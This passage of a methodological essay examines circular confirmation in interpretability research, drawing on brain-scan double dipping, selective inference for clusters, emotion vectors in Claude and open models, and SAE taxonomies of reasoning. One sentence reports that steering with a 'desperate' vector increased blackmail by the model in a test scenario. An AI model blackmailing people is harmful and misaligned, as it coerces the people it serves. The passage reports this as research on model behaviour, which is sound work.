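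Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, defend using the same data twice in this sense. Climate scientists often set uncertain quantities, such as the cooling effect of aerosols, by finding the values that best fit past temperatures. Many of them believe that those temperatures cannot then count in favour of the model. Steele and Werndl answer that in Bayesian reasoning the same data properly do both jobs. For evidence E and a general model M with possible settings s, the support depends on

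P(E | M) = sum over s of P(E | M, s) · P(s | M)

Steele and Werndl cite a comparison between climate models with only human influences and models with natural influences as well. The researchers used the temperature record to set the aerosol effect, and all the best-fitting versions included natural influences. The same record therefore both set the aerosol effect and supported the models with natural influences. Steele and Werndl argue that the real mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. In the held-out case above, a match is seven times as likely if the model is organised by T. Counting that factor twice would give a probability of 0.98 that the model is organised by T, instead of 0.875.

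Their argument rules out a blanket ban on tuning, but it doesn't show that the tuned match is good evidence. Their formula averages the fit over all plausible settings, while a researcher who tunes k usually reports only the best fit. If T matched at k = 4 and at none of nine other plausible values, the average fit would be poor. A researcher who wants to follow Steele and Werndl should publish the agreement at every value of k tried, and do the same for a rival taxonomy.

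A further objection to the second premise is that luck is a poor explanation for a close match with a detailed taxonomy, such as the one Shani and colleagues found. That is true, but a model that isn't organised by T need not be random. Pleasant sentences tend to share words like "smiled" and "loved", so clusters that follow vocabulary could match a list of feelings quite well.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls this a circular analysis of knowledge. It happens when a researcher tests a new idea against a weak alternative that leaves out something already known that explains the result. Rubinov's deliberately silly example is "cosmicity", the resemblance between the brain and the universe, which both contain billions of nested, interacting elements. The brain would easily score higher on cosmicity than a random network, but only because of structure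 neuroscientists already know about. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies in about a decade. The remedy is to generate comparison data that keep everything known and are otherwise random. For the twelve sentences, that would mean checking whether the clusters match the feelings better than shared vocabulary alone would predict.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

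Neuroscientists debated circularity well before interpretability researchers did. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) criticised what they called double dipping, or using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. A brain scan records activity in around 100,000 small cubes of tissue called voxels, so researchers usually select some of them to analyse.

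To show the effect, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the scans only after this selection, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

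They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equally good results. They had split the data only after selecting voxels, so the selection had already favoured voxels that happened to behave alike in both halves. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore been right about one finding and wrong about the other, and the researchers could not have told which from its results alone.

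Selection can distort results even when the thing selected is real. In a simulation, the team created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by selecting voxels that were more active in A than in D, using a strict statistical threshold. In 20 of 100 runs, the selected voxels were significantly more active in A than in B, an error that a correct test would produce in only about five runs.

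Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them and couldn't tell for another 20. They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or may not have affected the main claim.

The same mistake is easy to make with an SAE. A researcher could search tens of thousands of latents for those that respond to T's categories, then use the same texts to show that the chosen latents separate those categories. Peng and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data. A researcher who can't split the data can ask, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend, how often the same search would find an effect this strong in pure noise.

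### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Clustering creates a version of the problem that fresh data doesn't fix. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, studied what happens when researchers cluster data and then test whether the clusters differ. If you cut a single round cloud of points down the middle, the points on the left will have a different average position from those on the right because of the cut. An ordinary test will call the difference significant, even though there is only one cloud.

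Collecting new points doesn't help. To test them, the researcher has to assign each one to a cluster by its position, so the new points on the left differ from those on the right for the same reason as before.

Gao and colleagues correct the test by taking the clustering into account. If D is the distance between the two cluster averages and d is the distance observed, their p-value is in essence

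P(D ≥ d, given that the algorithm produces these two clusters and their true averages are equal)

To make this calculable, they hold the rest of the data fixed, move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, and record the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one simulated example, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm would return the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore measures whether 4 is large compared with other distances above 2.8, while an ordinary test would compare it with all distances from zero up.

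Gao and colleagues tried the correction on real data. They took 600 immune cells of one type, memory T cells, and divided them into three clusters by gene activity. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference. The corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, which are no evidence of one. When they instead mixed 200 cells from each of three types, the clusters matched the types almost exactly, and the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

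The corrected test can also miss real differences. On measurements of 107 penguins, it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly separate on a plot. It correctly showed no evidence of a difference between two clusters of the same species. The test also assumes normally distributed noise of known size, but in practice researchers have to estimate that size.

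Later papers extended the approach. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) adapts it to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers differences in one measurement at a time, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) compares several clusters at once.

In interpretability, these tests can show that two clusters of activations differ by more than the clustering itself would produce, but not that the clusters correspond to feelings. They also treat k as fixed, so they don't correct for a researcher who tried ten values of k and kept the one that matched T.

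New data is more useful for testing whether a clustering agrees with a taxonomy. In the brain-scanning study, the labels didn't depend on the scans because the experimenters knew which picture each person had seen. Human labels for sentences don't depend on activations either. If a clustering matched the psychologist's list by luck, the match should not hold on new labelled sentences.

### Models trained on human text

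The strongest objection to the argument is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human categories. A model that predicts such writing well probably has to distinguish anger from sadness. It is therefore unsurprising to find those categories, and the model may well be organised by them regardless of how the researcher chose k.

Researchers disagree about how closely language models' concepts resemble human ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that language models and other cognitive systems converge on concepts similar to those of humans. The paper contrasts this hypothesis with a survey that found no principled reason for the features SAEs extract to be understandable to people, and suggested they might become less so as models grow.

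Suppose the hypothesis is right, and the probability that the model is organised by T is 0.90 before any test. A match from the tuned search in the table raises it to 0.91, while passing the held-out test would raise it to 0.98. After the tuned search, the researcher can be confident, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the experiment. The objection therefore gives a reason to believe the claim without making the match better evidence for it.

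The objection also has little bearing on granularity. People write about feelings in both broad and fine terms, so training on human text makes "unpleasant" a plausible category, and "fury" and "boredom" as well, without favouring a list of four over a list of twelve. Working with a Llama model, Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic finding that SAEs yield latents people can name, but they had trouble telling latents with similar themes apart. Even if we were certain that a model has human concepts, we might not know how finely it divides them.

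### What researchers claim

The third premise is false when researchers claim only what they tested, for example that 34 clusters agree with 34 human categories better than chance.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what each claim's method could establish. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, since a verb like "encodes" means different things to different readers. Their sample included claims of every kind, so the figure doesn't show how common circular confirmation is, and each paper has to be checked for it individually.

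### Neighbouring problems

Calibration can look just like circular confirmation. A researcher might adjust k until the clusters separate sentences about family from sentences about work, and then use that k to study feelings. This is fine unless the researcher presents the separation of family and work as a discovery. However, a k that suits topics may not suit feelings.

Some methods can't detect any categories except the expected ones. Joshi and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure the model uses because it doesn't fit the form they are looking for. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. The probe for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" can detect only those two categories. Its success isn't circular, because it can pass a fair test on new sentences, but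 more sentences with the same two labels won't reveal other categories.

Overfitting means adjusting settings to accidents of a particular sample, so the match disappears on a new one. When the confirmation is circular, the match sometimes reappears on a new sample. If the clusters follow vocabulary, for example, it will reappear because new pleasant sentences will contain much the same words as the old ones. Repeating the analysis on fresh sentences can therefore rule out a lucky sample, but it can't show that feelings organise the activations, rather than the words that go with them.

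## Label sets fixed in advance: the case of emotions

Emotions are the clearest case of researchers bringing their own taxonomy to a model, because psychology and everyday speech offer so many ready-made lists of them. In 2026, one team built a direction in activation space for each of 171 emotion words and studied how the directions relate to each other. Another team took comments that people had sorted into 28 emotion categories and checked whether activations group the same way.

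### From 171 words to 171 vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They instructed the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

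They turned the stories into vectors in four steps:

1. Average the activations over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over an emotion's 1,200 stories to get one list of numbers, ā_e.
3. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions, ā, which gives v_e = ā_e − ā.
4. Record activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the directions that account for half of their variation, and remove those directions from every v_e.

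Each vector then works as a linear probe for its emotion.

To see how the vectors relate, the team clustered them using k-means with several values of k. At k = 10, they found the groups easy to interpret, such as one for joy and excitement and another for anger and hostility. Claude named each group. The team also ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ranged from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and ranged from serene to agitated or playful. Psychologists call these dimensions valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is).

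A 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian included human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the 171 words. The first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

### What the word list guarantees

Some of these results follow largely from the method, and others could have come out differently.

| Result | Certain or nearly certain in advance | Open until the test |
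|---|---|---|
| 171 emotion vectors | Any 171 labels give one vector each | Whether a vector responds to its emotion in new text |
| Ten interpretable groups | K-means returns ten groups, and near-synonyms mostly end up together | Which families of emotion merge and which stay apart |
| Two leading components | Some component comes first, and it describes a difference between emotions | That it runs from unpleasant to pleasant |
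| Correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 | Neither value | Both values |

The vectors themselves are the weakest evidence, because the same four steps would have produced 171 profession vectors from stories about 171 professions. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could extract many other concepts, and they don't claim a special status for emotions.

The word list partly determines the groups because it contains many near-synonyms, such as "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified" and "panicked". A writer will produce much the same story for "frightened" as for "scared". K-means also counts every word equally, so whoever writes the list influences the groups by deciding how many words each family of emotions gets.

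Step 3 has a less obvious effect. Subtracting the average makes the 171 vectors sum to zero, so for every emotion e

v_e · (sum of the other 170 vectors) = −‖v_e‖²

The right-hand side is negative, so every vector must point partly away from at least one other. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors for joy and sadness point partly away from each other. The subtraction guarantees that some pairs will be opposed, but not that joy will be opposed to sadness rather than, say, surprise.

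The design also limits what the analysis can find. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so differences between topics mostly cancel out in the averages. Suppose each of the twelve feelings in the earlier example had one sentence about family and one about work, and a researcher averaged each pair before clustering. The twelve averages could not split into family and work, even if that was the largest difference among the original sentences. Similarly, the figure of 26% describes the differences among 171 averages, not a share of everything the model computes while reading a story. The study was not designed to test whether emotion matters more than topic in the model's activations.

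Tests on new text are stronger evidence, since the vectors can fail them. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their vectors over a large collection of ordinary documents and found that the passages with the strongest responses did illustrate the right emotions. Another probe, which they had trained on dialogues to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, including hidden emotions, failed the same test. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 up to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, its strongest responses came from passages with little emotional content, and the team concluded that it had probably overfitted to its training data.

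### Valence holds up better than arousal

Other researchers have repeated the procedure on models whose activations anyone can inspect. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied it to Google's Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant. The words and the prompt were the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories. The first component accounted for 27% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, and the second correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.67. These correlations are imprecise because only 45 words had ratings. The 95% interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the gap between 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could easily be chance.

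The arousal result depended on the length of the word list. When Hollowell repeated the component analysis on random sets of 27 words, arousal moved off the second component in two sets out of three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Arousal also moved off that component when the analysis used only the 45 words with human ratings. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. The model and its activations were the same each time, so the choice of words determined whether arousal came out as one of the two main dimensions.

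The choice of stories matters too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), another replication, used the same 171 words with two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories and then read both sets. At the best layer, the correlation with human valence reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 on Apertus's stories but reached 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's. Since it was higher on Gemma's stories in both models, the difference probably comes from the stories. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they haven't tested this.

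Valence has now been the leading dimension in four models from three developers, with different writers and two sets of human ratings. It is reasonable to conclude that the main difference among emotion words, as language models process them, is between pleasant and unpleasant. The evidence that arousal is the second dimension is much weaker.

### How much of this is already in the words

Sofroniew and colleagues treated the match with human psychology as a sanity check on their vectors. They expected that a simple embedding model, applied to their stories "or even to the emotion words themselves", might show similar structure. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words tend to appear near it. If such lists already contain the structure, then finding it in a large model is stronger evidence about how people use words than about how the model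 processes emotion.

Later papers support this concession. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted directions in GloVe, a widely used set of static word embeddings, to human ratings of 13,915 English words. The directions correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence and 0.58 for arousal. These results show that valence can be recovered from static embeddings, but not that it is their main dimension, because the directions were fitted to the ratings, whereas Claude's first component was found without them.

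For a closer comparison, Hollowell repeated the whole procedure on Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. The first component correlated with human valence at 0.48 in the embeddings, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which rose only to 0.99 in the layers above. The correlation with human arousal rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.67. So the model's layers contribute most to the representation of arousal, which is also the dimension that depends most on the choice of words and stories.

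The ban on naming the emotion was meant to make the vectors reflect concepts and not just words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested whether it does. The original stories are not public, so the paper used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same prompt. It represented each story as the plain average of its words' static embeddings, ignoring word order. Vectors built from these averages identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. The static embedding of the emotion's name, used without any stories, was right 28% to 33% of the time. Stories about grief share vocabulary whether or not they contain the word "grief".

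This confirms a worry from the previous section, that clusters of sentences might reflect shared vocabulary and still match a list of feelings. It doesn't show that Claude's vectors contain only vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared messages that were identical except for one number. In one, a user says they took a certain dose of the painkiller Tylenol and feel great. In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" responded more strongly to 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than to 1,000 mg. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word embeddings can't address this kind of test. The result is good evidence that the vector tracks a message's meaning, but it doesn't show how many emotions the model distinguishes.

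### What steering adds

The strongest evidence in the Anthropic study comes from changing the activations. The team wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower scores (r = −0.74).

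They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it processed the descriptions of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 212-point advantage wins 77% of the time. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation between the vector and the scores (r = 0.85).

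These results show that the vectors affect what the model does, which neither clustering nor a correlation with human ratings could show. They provide less evidence that the model distinguishes all 35 emotions on the list. The vectors ranged from those associated with liking an activity to those associated with disliking it. If steering worked only through the part of each vector that separates pleasant from unpleasant, "blissful" would still raise scores, "hostile" would still lower them, and the correlation across the 35 could still be high. To show that the model uses 35 distinct emotions here, one would have to remove the shared pleasant-unpleasant part from each vector and find that the remainders still have different effects.

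### What 171 axes leave out

Critics can object that a study with 171 chosen axes cannot show what lies outside them. Since the 171 vectors sum to zero, they span at most 170 dimensions. An activation in Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 numbers, so it can change in at least 4,438 independent directions without changing its projection onto any emotion vector. If the model had a state that affected its behaviour much as an emotion does but matched no English emotion word, the method would either miss it or spread it across nearby emotion vectors.

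Sofroniew and colleagues found examples of both problems themselves. They built a second set of vectors from dialogues between two speakers with different emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions resembled the originals but were almost perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotions. Claude therefore has at least two directions for "angry", and the stories had revealed only one of them. The team found the second because they thought of a new kind of data. They had no hint of it from the 171 words. The word list also has no entry for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry, but the team found a representation of it.

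A vector can also respond to more than the emotion it is named after. The "surprised" vector became active when a user mentioned an attached contract and the model found no file. The team suggests that it may respond broadly to situations that violate an assumption. A researcher who started with a list of reasoning steps might have found much the same vector and called it "noticing a contradiction".

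How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Testing whether desperation makes a model more likely to blackmail people requires a good vector for desperation, not a complete list of the model's states. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding their "desperate" vector did increase blackmail in a test scenario, and states missing from their list don't undermine that result. They also say that models presumably represent hunger, fatigue and disorientation. The objection is stronger against their statement that the ten groups "align well with intuitive taxonomies of emotion concepts". Because they grouped only emotion words, they could not have found a group that combined emotions with something else.

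The 171 names on the list also need not correspond to 171 separate units. Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and looked at the 20 passages with the strongest response for each vector. Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear could have produced 320 different passages, but they produced only 72. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. Hollowell describes the fear vectors as behaving, on these passages, like a single detector for a racing heart. The vectors may still differ on milder passages, but anyone who used them as sixteen separate alarms would find that they mostly went off together.

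### Comments that people had already sorted

The 171 vectors are averages, and averaging hides how single texts are arranged, so they can't show whether emotion categories organise a model's activations. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, tested this on GoEmotions, a collection of comments from the website Reddit that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They kept the 36,308 comments with exactly one label. The dataset also comes with two coarser versions of its taxonomy, so each comment has a place at three levels:

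- 28 labels, such as "nervousness" or "pride"
- seven families, such as fear or joy, including neutral
- four kinds of sentiment: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral

The team ran the comments through seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between one and nine billion parameters. They gave the model each comment with an instruction to name the emotion it expressed, and recorded the activation at the last position of the input, just before the model would answer. Shani's earlier study of furniture and birds took its cluster counts from psychologists, whereas here the team tried every number of clusters, k, from 2 to 35.

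The researchers scored each clustering by the silhouette method, and k = 2 scored highest in all seven models. They then matched one cluster to positive comments and the other to negative comments. The share of comments in the expected cluster, averaged across the two kinds, was between 78% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neutral comments, a third of the data, didn't fit neatly into either cluster.

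The 28 labels were much harder to find in the clusters. With k = 28, the adjusted mutual information between clusters and labels peaked at only 0.17 to 0.21. Two comments landed in the same cluster 14% to 18% of the time if they had the same label, 5% to 6% if they had different labels from the same family, and about 3% if they came from different families. The models thus tended to confuse emotions that people also consider close. Fear and nervousness were one of the three most entangled pairs in every model.

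Linear probes on the same activations did far better at the fine level. The team measured them by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines how many of the label's comments the probe finds with how often it is right when it uses the label. Macro F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The probes scored 0.36 to 0.40 on the 28 labels, where guessing labels in proportion to how common they are would score about 0.04. They scored 0.51 to 0.56 on the seven families and 0.62 to 0.65 on the four sentiments. Part of that rise reflects an easier task, since the same guessing would score about 0.14 with seven labels and 0.25 with four.

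Probes can recover the 28 labels from these models' activations fairly well, but the labels are not the main categories organising those activations. From the same activations, a researcher who had only trained probes could have reported that the models represent 28 emotions, and one who had only run the clustering could have reported two. The second report would also be too simple, because the average activations for the 28 labels varied along roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, far more than a division into positive and negative would need.

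### How many clusters each level needs

Iyer and colleagues also measured how many clusters it takes to recover each level of the taxonomy. For each level, they calculated the adjusted mutual information at every number of clusters k from 2 to 35. They define k95 as the smallest k that reaches 95% of the highest value. A low k95 means that adding more clusters improves agreement very little.

| Level of the taxonomy | Number of labels | k95 across the seven models |
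|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 28 | 13–17 |
| Families | 7 | 3–6 |
| Sentiment | 4 | 2–4 |

As with the twelve sentences, the adjusted score falls when a clustering is finer than the taxonomy, so agreement with a short list of labels will usually peak at a small k. We therefore learn little from the order of the rows. It is more interesting that agreement with the 28 labels peaks at only about half that many clusters.

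This shortfall has two possible explanations. The models may blur about half of the distinctions, or the shortfall may come partly from the very uneven sizes of the labels. "Neutral" has 12,823 comments, while grief, pride, nervousness and relief together have 263, or 0.7% of the total. Mutual information weights each label by its number of comments, so a model whose activations formed 28 perfectly clean groups could come very close to its best score with no separate clusters for the rare emotions. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of comments per label would show how much of the shortfall the uneven sizes explain. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't done this for all seven models.

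Iyer and colleagues call the pattern "overcompression" relative to the GoEmotions taxonomy, which suggests that 28 is the right number of labels and that the models fall short of it. But clustering the human judgments in GoEmotions also produced broad sentiment groups, and the people labelling the comments often disagreed about nervousness. Iyer and colleagues say they have shown a mismatch with one dataset's labels, not with how people represent emotions.

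### The taxonomy still shaped the method

The clustering itself used no labels, but the labels influenced which activations were clustered. Before the main experiment, the team compared several ways of extracting activations from the smallest Llama model and kept the one whose clusters agreed best with the GoEmotions labels. Giving the model only the comment produced an agreement of 0.11 at the best layer. Adding the instruction to name the emotion raised it to 0.17. Averaging over the comment's tokens instead of reading the last position lowered it to 0.05. For the other analyses, the team also picked the layer in each model where agreement with the 28 labels was highest.

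As with the tuned search in the previous section, this kind of selection makes a match less informative, so a failure to match is more informative than a match. The selection therefore strengthens the team's main conclusion, that the activations are organised more coarsely than the 28 labels. The team had chosen the prompt, the position and the layer to favour those labels, and the clearest division still had two groups.

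The prompt weakens the claim that positive and negative feeling organises the activations. The models had just read an instruction to identify an emotion, and the team recorded the activation from which each model was about to produce its answer, so it is not surprising that the activations vary with the answer. Given only the comments, the same models might group them mainly by topic or writing style. The result therefore applies to models working on a question about emotion, and the team describes its activations as prompted for emotion throughout.

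A fairer test of whether emotion organises the activations would leave out the instruction, fix the position and layer in advance, and compare emotion labels with labels for topic and style. The Anthropic study couldn't provide such a test either, because it averaged out differences in topic. The two studies give good evidence that pleasant versus unpleasant is the broadest distinction among emotions in these models, but they don't show how large that distinction is compared with everything else in a text.

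### Brains and bodies show the same gap

Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) used three kinds of data to compare classifiers trained on emotion labels with clustering methods that determined the number of clusters automatically.

In the first, 16 people had their brains scanned while they imagined themselves in scenarios meant to make them feel happy, sad or afraid. A classifier trained on each person's scans identified the intended emotion 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Clustering the same scans gave one cluster for eight people, two for six and three for the other two, and the clusters mixed all three emotions. Unlike the clusters in the language models, they didn't follow valence or arousal either. To check that the method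 could find real categories, the researchers tested it on artificial scans that contained three, and it detected them better than chance even with very heavy noise.

The second dataset contained heart measurements from 46 people during their daily lives. They described their feelings in their own words whenever their heart rate changed sharply while they weren't moving. The third contained ratings of 2,185 video clips on scales such as pleasantness and effort. In both, trained classifiers beat chance, and the clusters again mixed the emotion labels.

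Azari and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Emotion categories may be real divisions in the brain and body that are too faint, compared with other activity there, for clustering to detect. Or a category such as fear may cover varied states with no common pattern, in which case a classifier can still succeed by using regularities that the chosen scenarios happen to share. Both explanations could also apply to language models. A model might distinguish 28 emotions only faintly compared with topic and style, or a classifier might tell the emotions apart mostly by vocabulary.

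Azari and colleagues also found that the human taxonomy is less settled than its use as a standard suggests. The video clips came from a study in which viewers picked from 34 emotion words, and the original researchers concluded that the answers contained 24 to 26 distinct categories. When Azari and colleagues analysed the same answers, one standard method suggested five categories, and another found no smaller set that could replace the 34. A researcher testing whether a model has the same number of emotions as humans would first have to decide which of these numbers is correct for humans.

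## Cluster counts and dictionary sizes chosen because people can name the result

The emotion studies began with lists of labels that any reader can inspect. Unsupervised methods such as clustering and SAEs train without labels, but researchers still decide which sizes to try, how to choose among the results and what to call the units. Human categories can influence each of these decisions, and they are harder to spot there than in a list of 171 words.

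### Five to fifty kinds of reasoning

Some language models, called "thinking models", write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually make them by training a base model further. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied what this extra training adds, for which they needed a list of the kinds of step that thinking models take. Earlier researchers had written such lists by hand. One consists of verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Venhoff and colleagues considered hand-made lists subjective, so they used SAEs to find patterns "without imposing pre-existing assumptions about how models reason".

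They collected reasoning from nine thinking models on 12,102 exam questions in many subjects. The training data contained 430,122 sentences, and the team averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens to get one activation per sentence. Their SAEs allowed at most three active latents per sentence and had no sparsity penalty. For each model they tried all 60 combinations of six layers and ten dictionary sizes, which ranged from 5 to 50 latents in steps of 5.

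These dictionaries are tiny: an activation in one of the smaller models has 1,536 numbers, and most researchers would use a dictionary several times larger than that. Venhoff and colleagues say the size represents the number of reasoning mechanisms "we expect a model to use". They set the cap at three because they assume that one to three kinds of reasoning characterise each sentence.

Both guesses are reasonable, and the team states them openly, but they are assumptions about how models reason, and they came before the data. Because the search stopped at 50 categories, it could not have returned 500. The claim to have imposed no assumptions is fair for the content of the categories, which came from the activations, but not for their number.

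Venhoff and colleagues also argue that a small dictionary captures "the most fundamental axes of reasoning variation rather than incidental linguistic detail". An SAE this small must keep whatever reduces its error most, but that need not be reasoning, since exam sentences about contract law and heat transfer differ in much more than their reasoning. A small dictionary may also be unnecessary. If large SAEs keep their broad latents in thinking models, as Peng and colleagues found in embedding models, researchers could look for broad kinds of reasoning in a large dictionary.

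### Scores that reward good descriptions

Reconstruction error can't choose the size, because it tends to fall as the dictionary grows. Venhoff and colleagues instead scored how well each SAE's latents worked as a written taxonomy. For each latent, o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read 100 of the sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same group, then wrote a title and a description. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the results in three ways:

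- For consistency, the grader read a description along with sentences from inside and outside the category, and decided which ones belonged. The score is the average F1 over the categories.
- For completeness, it rated from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fitted the category it was in.
- For independence, it rated how similar each pair of categories was in function. The score is the share of pairs with a similarity below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

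The SAE's score is the average of the three, all of which depend on English descriptions. If a latent tracked something real that o4-mini couldn't describe well, the score would fall, so the search favours sizes at which the latents are easy to describe. Completeness also covers less than its name suggests, because it tests only whether sentences fit the categories they are in. A model could have a kind of step that no latent captures, and the score might hardly change.

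The independence score has a further problem, which is arithmetical. Suppose every category has exactly one near-duplicate. With n categories there are n/2 similar pairs among n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all, so

independence = 1 − 1/(n − 1)

Ten categories would score 0.89 and fifty would score 0.98, though both lists are equally full of duplicates.

Venhoff and colleagues also tried measuring independence from the SAE, using the cosine similarity between its latents' directions. The similarities were close to 1 for every SAE, possibly because all the sentence activations share a large common component. The directions were therefore nearly identical, and the measure couldn't distinguish one dictionary from another. The evidence that the categories are distinct still comes from one language model reading what another had written.

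The combined score rose with dictionary size, so maximising it would have favoured larger dictionaries. The team instead looked for an elbow, the point beyond which extra categories add little, and placed it at 10 to 20 categories across the models overall. For the taxonomies they used, they chose between 5 and 15 categories, explaining that some models' elbows were lower. Locating an elbow requires judging when an improvement is too small to matter, and here there is no criterion outside the score for making that judgement.

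Rescaling makes the judgement harder to check. Before averaging the three scores, the team rescaled each one so that a model's worst combination of layer and size got 0 and its best got 1. If consistency had varied only between 0.80 and 0.84, a value of 0.81 would have become 0.25. A clear bend in the rescaled curve could therefore reflect trivial differences in the original scores.

The graders were also only moderately reliable. Their agreement with human annotators was between 0.45 and 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. On clearly defined categories, it rose to 0.80 or more. This is enough to distinguish a sensible taxonomy from a muddled one, but probably not to determine whether a model uses ten kinds of reasoning or fifteen.

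### What the naming step adds

o4-mini, which named the latents, had instructions to identify the "precise cognitive function" that the sentences served. GPT-4.1-mini, which did the grading, had instructions to look past a sentence's topic to its function. A latent that responded to a topic would therefore tend to be named after a kind of thinking.

There are signs that this happened. A human annotator titled the 15 latents of one model without seeing o4-mini's titles. Venhoff and colleagues judged that eight titles matched, six matched in part and one did not. Where they differed, the human tended to name the subject matter, for example calling one latent "Calculate physical properties" when o4-mini called it "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues think o4-mini's titles better capture the role in reasoning. But o4-mini had instructions to name a role, so we can't tell from its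 title alone whether the latent responds to the role or the subject matter. Testing the latent on sentences that apply formulas in economics, and on sentences about physics that apply none, would separate the two readings.

The smallest model's ten latents include one called "Legal Findings and Conclusions". Its description covers rulings and judgments, and excludes sentences that only present evidence or raise questions. But in the sentence that activates it most, a buyer has sued a seller, and the seller wants advice on whether their contract requires arbitration. That sentence contains no finding or conclusion, so the latent seems to respond at least partly to law as a subject. At least four of the other latents are for doing or recalling mathematics, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomies lean towards mathematical reasoning even though the questions covered many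 fields.

These examples also count in the method's favour, because the team did not simply reproduce the list that earlier researchers had written by hand. The team did not train the SAEs to find verification or backtracking, and most of the ten names have little to do with either.

### Whether steering vindicates the taxonomy

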